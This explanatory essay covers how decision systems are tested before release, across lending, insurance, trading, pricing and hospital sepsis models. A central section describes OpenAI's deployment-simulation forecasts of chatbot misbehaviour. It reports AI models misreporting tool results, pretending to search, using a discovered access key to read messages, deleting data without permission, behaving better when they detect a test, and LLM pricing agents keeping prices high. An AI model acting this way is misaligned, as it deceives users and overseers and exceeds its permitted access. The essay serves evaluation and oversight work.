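The lender knows whether the 700 people who would lose their approval repaid. Suppose 390 of the 500 in group A repaid (78%) and 170 of the 200 in group B did (85%). At the earlier break-even point of 80%, the new rules would remove unprofitable borrowers from group A and profitable ones from group B. The margin of error on 200 loans is about five points, so the lender should look at those 200 files before drawing a conclusion. The lender has no repayment records for the 800 newly approved people because of selective labels.

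A replay should also compare prices. Both sets of rules approve 5,300 of the same people, 4,700 in group A and 600 in group B. If the new rules lower group A's average interest rate by 0.05 percentage points and raise group B's by 0.40 percentage points, the average for all 5,300 barely changes. A lender that checked only the overall average would miss the increase for group B.

The files have to look as they did on the day of the original decision. FinRegLab warns about "leakage", where test data include information that the model would not have in use. If the lender pulls fresh credit reports for last year's applicants, some will show the defaults that the model is supposed to predict.

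Even a careful replay leaves out changes that happen after release. A recession or a new advertising campaign, for example, may shift the mix of applicants. Lenders can explore such shifts by altering the data, such as by cutting everyone's income by 10%, and rerunning the applications, but they have to guess which changes to try.

Staff decisions are harder to reconstruct. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that automatically approves scores of 700 or more, rejects those below 600 and reviews the rest further. If a new model moves 900 applications from automatic approval into the middle band, the lender has no record of what its loan officers would have done with them.

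Outcomes can change too, because a higher interest rate may itself cause defaults (the performative prediction problem).

### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Replayed cases are harder to score when the system is a language model than when it judges loan applications, because a language model writes free text and developers cannot list every way a reply might go wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's five-step method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

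1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with a model already in use. They keep each conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply in a setting that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
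4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model uses them to label the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

If the grader flags 40 of 100,000 simulated replies for inventing facts, the forecast is 40 per 100,000. Freezing the grader's instructions keeps the researchers from redefining "inventing facts" once they see what happened.

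Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as false claims to have finished a task.

The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build its models into their own software. Lenders and insurers would probably use a model in one of those ways, so the published rates are weak evidence of how often it would misbehave for them. They would need to simulate their own traffic to estimate that.

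### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method distinguishes common misbehaviours from rare ones, but not that it gets the rates right, because the correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were five times too low.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly care whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of difficult requests on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold in those nine, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). In three of their six misses, the challenging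 prompts predicted no change because no model had failed any of the questions about extremism. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong. The table gives some of them, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
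|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts the model had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, but it underestimated the calculator behaviour 21-fold. An estimate that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been about threefold too low.

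Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would not change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which reflects how unlikely each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. A few common misbehaviours dominate this average, and without the category for untrue facts, the simulation would have scored better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The method therefore seems most useful when a new system differs a lot from the old one. An auditor should always report the "no change" forecast next to the simulated one.

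The evidence for forecasts made entirely before release is weaker than the headline results. Williams and colleagues registered a set of predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved their simulation and replaced the predictions on April 20. They had not yet looked at the outcomes, but the model was already in use. The original predictions beat the challenging prompts by a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.13). The revised predictions did better, and the result was borderline (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected errors in the comparison.

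The search for unknown problems has succeeded once so far. The calculator behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit found it when they later simulated that release. Finding one fairly common behaviour is only a limited test of an audit's sensitivity. The audit is also likely to miss rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

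### Input error and environment error

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate these two sources, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own real conversations. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the actual rate. Then

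F/R = (F/S) × (S/R).

F and S come from the same model in the same simulated setting, so F/S measures the error from the inputs. S and R both reflect conversations with GPT-5.4, so S/R measures the error from the environment. If F is 10, S is 20 and R is 10, the two errors are each a factor of two in opposite directions, so they cancel and the forecast matches R exactly.

Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest forecasting errors at OpenAI. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Banks can have the same problem. FinRegLab notes that differences between development and production software can inadvertently change a credit model's output.

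Measuring S requires conversations with the new model, so nobody can calculate this split before release. But a lender can do a similar check on its current system. If its records show 6,000 approvals last year and rerunning the same rules on the same applications produces 5,700, the replay does not match the real process. The lender should find out why before trusting the replay's results for new rules.

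Input error was smaller in this study, perhaps because the releases followed one another closely and people used them in similar ways. The researchers caution that their results do not show the method would work for a new model with very different capabilities. They also suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models.

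### Simulated tools

Many AI systems now take actions such as searching records, changing files and sending messages, which makes simulation riskier. If an insurer's unreleased model can send real denial letters during a test, the test can cause the harm it is meant to predict. But without working tools the model cannot do its job, and the results reveal little about how it would behave after release.

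OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw one real and one simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

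OpenAI included simulations of both ChatGPT and internal traffic in its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's next major model, describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a service's secret access key and used it to read messages. Few people writing tests by hand would have thought to include an access key in a task about duplicate notifications.

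The judge picked the simulated version as real in 42.6% of these comparisons, so the simulations are good but sometimes distinguishable from the real versions. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, language models also simulated all the tools, and Astra sometimes identified inaccuracies in the simulation.

### Awareness of being tested

Unlike a conventional credit-scoring model, a language model can recognise a test, and may then behave better than it would in use. To measure how recognisable different tests were, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete runs and classify each as a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

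The researchers also read the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of runs in tests for cheating and deception, but in 0.12% of real conversations. On this and two other measures, including the detector's judgments, the simulated conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

The result for Astra was less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI reasonably gives more weight to the judge's 42.6%, because several models produced the original traffic and may differ in how often they mention tests. Astra also still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when the researchers excluded every task in which either model showed awareness. But a model can recognise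 a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness in 41% to 51% of its own Astra tests, depending on the setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

When a lender tests a language model, the model is less likely to recognise the test if the application files are real rather than invented. In the earlier ranking experiment, the newer models usually identified a fairness test when the candidates' files differed only in name. Ordinary applications, with their missing fields and odd spellings, contain far fewer signs of a test.

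### A version for outsiders

Outside auditors cannot access a company's private conversations, so they need a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants shared their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers had three newer models write a new final reply in each of 100,000 conversations. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

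Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. In tests with WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1's calculator behaviour appeared at close to its real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. Still, the range containing 95% of the forecasts ran from about 11 times too low to about 11 times too high. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories involving tool use and carrying out tasks than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting.

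Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's reasoning, which graders use to detect some kinds of dishonesty. Hiding it raised the average error for those categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold and made forecasts of how often models conceal uncertainty about three times worse.

The closest equivalent to WildChat in US lending is probably the public mortgage data used in the neighbourhood experiment. An outside researcher with access to a lender's model could run it on those applications, but the records lack some information lenders use, such as credit scores. OpenAI could measure how well WildChat worked only because it had private data to compare it with. A lender could do the same for the public mortgage data by replaying both those applications and its own private ones, then publishing how much the results differ.

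### Simulating people who react

OpenAI's method regenerates only one reply. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, but that may not hold for harms that develop slowly. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that tests without memory of earlier interactions can miss harms that emerge as a system adapts to one person. Cha offers no measurements, but the argument also applies to financial decisions, since each decision can affect the next application.

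Researchers first studied this with simple mathematical models. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues simulated how loans change credit scores. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can then expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. The lender in the earlier examples breaks even at 80%. If it lowers its cut-off for a disadvantaged group to 70%, it loses money on the extra loans, but the new borrowers' scores rise on average. If it goes down to 55%, the borrowers at the cut-off lose about 26 points on average. A rule that requires equal approval rates can therefore hurt the group it is meant to help if it forces the cut-off too low.

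D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended this to many rounds of lending in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). They simulated a lender that approved the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group in every round. The disadvantaged group received many more loans than under a lender that only maximised profit, but the gap in credit scores widened. Approval rates for creditworthy applicants, though equal in each round, were unequal over all the rounds combined. Suppose the lender approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in one round and 90% in the next. If group A has 100 such applicants in the first round and 900 in the second, and group B has the reverse, the combined approval rates are 86% for group A and 54% for group B.

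In both studies, the researchers chose how people would respond. If a default actually lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, the borrower's break-even point would fall from 67% to 50%, and lending at a 55% cut-off would help. Simulations like these can show that a policy might backfire and what that depends on, but estimating how likely that is requires evidence about real borrowers.

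Developers can use language models to simulate people without writing a formula for their behaviour. They can give a model a description of a customer and ask how that person would respond to an offer or a refusal. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, for instance, includes mental health tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad responses.

Evidence is mixed on how realistic such simulations are. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, which compared real people with their simulated counterparts in 19 studies. The correlation between real and simulated answers averaged only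 about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income.

Those weaknesses matter for an audit because the people most at risk from a wrongful denial often have unusual circumstances or little money, and the second study suggests that simulations represent them worst. Survey answers about what people think or would do are also easier to imitate than actual behavior, such as whether someone with a sick parent will spend three evenings on an appeal.

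An insurer can test simulated customers before relying on them. It could show them last year's denial letters and compare how many appeal with how many real patients did, broken down by age, income and illness. If the simulation gets last year's appeals wrong, there's little reason to trust its predictions about a new letter.

### An illustration with an insurer's claims queue

A hypothetical insurer receives 200,000 prior authorization requests a year and wants to use a language model to recommend approval or denial. It adapts OpenAI's method by drawing 20,000 recent requests at random and restoring each file to its state on arrival, without the reviewer's notes, the decision or any appeal. The model then processes the files in a copy of the insurer's software that can look up records but cannot send letters.

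The model recommends denial for 1,800 requests, or 9%. Doctors who don't work for the insurer check some of these files for unexpected problems and find that the model sometimes lists a scan as missing when it is in the file. The insurer adds this to its list of errors and finalizes the written criteria for judging a denial. The doctors then apply the criteria to 400 other denials chosen at random and find 60 wrong, or 15%. The forecast is that the model will wrongly recommend denying 1.35% of all requests (9% × 15%), or 2,700 a year.

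With 400 files, the margin of error on the 15% is about 3.5 percentage points, so the forecast could reasonably be from 1.0% to 1.7% of requests. If the doctors find that the current process wrongly denies 1.2%, the insurer can't tell whether the new model is better or worse. It would need a larger sample, or a direct comparison on requests that the two systems decide differently.

The method is less reliable when human reviewers are involved, because the 2,700 errors are recommendations and the old files do not show how reviewers would respond to them. If reviewers catch half, 1,350 patients a year are wrongly denied, and if they catch a tenth, 2,430 are. The insurer could ask reviewers to work through the simulated queue, but people also behave differently in tests. A reviewer who knows that outside doctors will check the results may spend ten minutes on a file that would normally get one.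 Mixing test files into the ordinary queue would reduce this effect.

In the final step of OpenAI's method, Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They could do this because the graders needed only the text of each reply. Outcomes arrive too late for an insurer to do the same, since it may take months to learn whether a patient's condition got worse after a denial. Doctors can judge the file sooner, but they will make some of the same mistakes as the model if the file is incomplete. A silent trial on live requests would at least let the insurer ask for missing records while they are still easy to obtain.

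Appeals are the hardest part to simulate because when the new model denies a request that the insurer originally approved, there is no appeal to replay. If reviewers accepted every recommendation, the insurer would issue 18,000 denials a year. At the earlier Medicare Advantage rates (12% appealed, 80% of appeals won), about 1,730 of them would be reversed. If a more confusing denial letter halved the appeal rate, only about 860 would be reversed. An insurer that counted reversals as errors would then record fewer errors, even though more patients had gone without treatment.

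## Market losses and tests of trading and pricing systems

Trading firms usually learn the outcome of a decision much sooner than insurers do, and listed companies have to report large losses. As a result, the failures of the broker Knight Capital in 2012 and Zillow's home-buying business in 2021 are unusually well documented. Knight's failure had nothing to do with a predictive model, and Zillow's was only partly related to one.

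### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software installation on its order-routing system. The system was ordinary software that made no predictions and did not learn from data, but an AI trading system needs the same kind of program to carry out its decisions.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's router sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled a customer's whole order. An old feature called Power Peg had once done this, using a counter to determine when to stop. New code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on August 1, 2012, reused the signal that used to switch Power Peg on.

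| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg |
| From July 27, 2012 | Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of eight servers |
| August 1, 8:01 am | An internal system sent the first of 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them |
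| 9:30 am | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without a working counter |
| About 45 minutes later | Knight stopped sending the orders |

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. The eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left Power Peg active on those too.

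According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have found the disabled counter. A check on the router's output, which Knight lacked, would have caught more kinds of error. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next order for that customer must be wrong, whatever the cause. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

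Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed only that problem. An auditor would do better to start with a list of possible failures and look for the control that would stop each one.

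### Zillow's home-price forecasts

Zillow, a property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. The business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. Zillow Group (2021) said on an earnings call that it had tested the idea with historical data and simulations, and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on its homes. It gained 5.76% on them in the second quarter of 2021 but expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

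In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to recover, and it announced that it would close its home-buying business (Zillow Group, 2021). The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

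Ordinary accuracy figures would have been of little use in measuring this risk. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the median error of its published home valuations as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for others. Those figures concern a home's current value, but Zillow needed to predict its price several months later. They also measure errors on individual homes, not the average error across many purchases. If a company buys 10,000 homes and misjudges each by about 7%, the average error is only about 0.07% if the errors are independent, but 7% if the company has misjudged the whole market in the same direction. At the year's average selling price of $387,600, the homes Zillow bought in the third quarter were worth about $3.75 billion, so each percentage point of shared error cost about $38 million.

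A buyer can also lose money using an unbiased pricing model because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a model overvalues half of all homes by 5% and undervalues the other half by 5%, and owners accept only offers above the true value. The buyer then overpays by 5% on every home it gets, although the model's average error is zero. The effect is weaker in practice because owners don't know the exact value, but only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it.

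Zillow's operations around the algorithm may have done as much harm as the forecasts. Court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court describe investors' allegations about "Project Ketchup", an effort to catch up with competitors. The investors allege that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. They also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay and the work it hired them for, that many contractors turned jobs down, and that unsold homes piled up. A 7% increase would be more than three times the two-point margin Zillow had set itself, and a test of the algorithm alone would not have included the managers' increases.

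Zillow argued on appeal that it did not reveal these manual increases until November 2021, which implies that it used them. How much they contributed to the losses has not been proved and may never be. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). A court must still approve the settlement.

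Zillow blamed price forecasts that missed in both directions by more than it had modelled as possible, along with shortages of labour and supplies. The second-quarter gain, at nearly three times the upper limit, was therefore also a warning that the forecasts were off, but a company that looks only for losses would have counted it as a success.

A better test would have replayed the final offers, including any increase added by staff, as lenders rerun old applications. It would have counted only the homes whose owners were likely to accept, allowed for slow renovations, and then lowered every resale price by 5%, 10% and 15%. This would have shown how much Zillow could lose per thousand homes, and the company could have capped its purchases accordingly, even though the test could not have predicted the 2021 market.

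### Why backtests flatter strategies

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices. Trading firms often summarise the result with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 8% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.8.

A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by chance. The standard error over T years of data is about 1/√T, so a measured ratio of 1 or −1 is unremarkable in a single year. This becomes a problem when a firm tries many strategies and keeps the best. The table shows the highest ratio to expect by chance if every strategy is worthless and their results are independent.

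| Strategies tried | One year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

A manager who saw only the winning backtest, with its ratio of 3.2, would reasonably be impressed, but its expected ratio in the next year is zero. Testing the winner on data that nobody used in the search would reveal the problem. This test works only once, because a researcher who keeps testing new ideas on the same held-out year is searching that year as well.

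An auditor therefore needs a record of every strategy the firm tried, including the discarded ones. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction that accounts for the number of trials, the length of the data and how often extreme returns occur. Variants of one idea tend to win and lose together, so 1,000 of them count as fewer than 1,000 independent trials, and estimating how many takes judgement.

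Trading costs can erase a profit that survives this correction. Suppose a strategy trades once a day, 250 days a year, and gains 0.05% per trade before costs, or about 12.5% a year. It makes about 2.5% a year if each trade costs 0.04% but loses about 2.5% if each costs 0.06%, so a small error in the assumed cost can make a losing strategy look profitable.

Large orders also move the price against the trader. By a common rule of thumb, the move is roughly the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily trading. For a stock with 2% volatility, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order four times as large moves it by about 0.4%. Past prices don't reflect orders that the firm never placed, so a backtest leaves out this effect. In an extreme case, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks, and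 the price of each moved by more than 10%.

Language models add another problem, because their training text may cover the test period. For example, a model asked to trade airline shares as if it were February 2020 may have been trained on later text about the pandemic. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that a language model could recall exact past values of economic indicators, and that telling it to ignore information after a given date did not reliably prevent this. Deleting names and dates may help, though a model can sometimes recognise an event from the remaining details. A safer test uses only prices from after the model's training ended.

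### Live tests of language models as traders

Several research groups have moved to testing models on live prices for this reason. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested six language models on US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and made them find and check their own information. Most earned poor returns and managed risk badly. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on US stocks and on Polymarket, where people bet on events. Models that ranked high on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, did not necessarily trade better.

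An AI trader combines an underlying model with a design built around it. Developers decide what news the trader receives, how it remembers past trades and whether several copies debate a decision. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live test that combines each design with several models, so that researchers can separate the effect of the design from the effect of the model. An auditor would have to test the exact combination that a firm plans to use.

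These tests avoid leaked answers, but luck can still affect their results. Fifty trading days are a fifth of a year, so the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.2. Among 21 traders with no skill and independent results, the best would show a ratio of about 4.2 by chance. Distinguishing a true ratio of 1 from zero with 95% confidence takes nearly four years of data, and the developers will have replaced the model several times by then.

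The trades in these three tests are also simulated, so they can't move the market. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 held in late 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Two made a profit, the better one about 22%, and the other four lost between about 30% and 63%. The contest included actual trading costs, but its orders were too small to show much about how prices would respond to a large fund's trades. All these results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may well trade better.

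The live tests show how much a model borrows under pressure, how concentrated its bets become and whether it stays within a loss limit. An examiner can learn this in weeks, but learning whether the model makes money takes much longer. A single firm's test also can't show what happens when many firms use the same model and sell together, a problem similar to that of lenders sharing an error.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

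A pricing system can harm people while making money for its owner. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated sellers whose programs set prices by trial and error. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. It sometimes tried a random price, and it used the profit it earned to update the table. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

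The researchers measured the result with the profit gain,

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0 when sellers compete fully and 1 when they earn as much as a single monopolist would. If sellers would earn $100 under full competition and $200 under monopoly, a gain of 0.85 means they earn $185. The average gain in the main experiment, which had two sellers, was about 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

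High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to undercut the other. The rival cut its price in response, and over the following rounds both prices rose back towards their old level. That response makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels keep their members from doing it.

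The usual objection is that the programs learn too slowly. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, about 850,000 in one representative case. A shop that changed its prices daily would take more than 2,000 years to get there, and its costs and customers would change in that time. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but then the result depends on how well the simulated rival matches the real one. The market in the study was also simple, with 15 possible prices and identical sellers in the main version, though prices stayed high when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

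The objection about speed is weaker for language models because they already have general knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices, sales and profits and could write notes for use in later rounds. The prompts set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and they were higher when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability than when it included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The models' notes often included concerns about starting a price war.

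In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simulated trading programs kept their profits high in two ways. In some markets, the programs punished aggressive rivals. In others, all the programs had wrongly learned from a few bad results to avoid aggressive trades. An examiner who looked only for punishment would miss the second behavior.

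None of these experiments shows that prices in real markets have risen. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the spread of pricing software in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). In local markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, as one would expect if it reduces competition. The researchers could not observe adoption directly and had to infer it from changes in the stations' pricing, so the finding is only suggestive.

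A backtest that ranks pricing programs by profit would put a colluding program first. To detect collusion before release, a firm has to run the program against copies of itself and against different rivals, compare the resulting prices with the competitive level, and force an occasional price cut to see how the program reacts.

### Limits, kill switches and testing rules

The US market access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid $12 million in the first enforcement action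 under the rule (SEC, 2013).

European Union rules on testing are more detailed. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from live trading and to check that they work with the exchange's systems. Before releasing an algorithm, a firm must set limits on things such as the number of instruments traded, the value of orders and the size of positions. It must also stress-test its systems with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

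The same regulation requires a kill switch that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. It also requires the system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. This control would have suited Knight's case particularly well because it works before anyone has found what is wrong. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the orders continued.

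Gradual release reveals a failure only if the early stages include the conditions that cause it. Knight installed its code over several days, but the exchange's new programme did not start until August 1, so the earlier stages probably never ran the faulty code. Similarly, a firm that gives a new trading model 1% of its capital in a calm month learns little about how the model would behave in a crash, or about price impact, which grows with order size.

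These rules aim mainly at orderly markets. A strategy chosen by luck from 1,000 backtests can pass all the tests and then lose money within its limits. The rules also don't apply to a company that buys houses. A kill switch would have helped Zillow less than it would have helped Knight, because a signed contract is harder to cancel than an order on an exchange. Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts in October 2021, but in November it still expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

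## Local validation, silent trials and pilots

An organisation can introduce a decision system in steps, so that few people depend on it before there is evidence that it works. Hospitals have published more about these steps than lenders or insurers. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages at Duke Health, a US hospital system: development, silent evaluation, small-scale use and general release. Local validation, a test on the organisation's own cases, ideally happens before anyone acts on the system's outputs, but it often happens later.

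| Step | Cases | Who sees the outputs | Who bears the risk of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | The organisation's own past cases | Examiners | Nobody |
| Silent trial | Live cases | Examiners | Nobody |
| Pilot | A limited number of live cases | Staff who make the decisions | People in the pilot |
| General release | All live cases | Staff who make the decisions | Everyone who applies |

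### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC, a measure of how accurately the model ranks patients by risk, of 0.76 to 0.83.

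Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. Much of the difference from Epic's result came from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whose doctors are already acting. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

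The model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709 (67%). Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the original in all four, but the results varied considerably.

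| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

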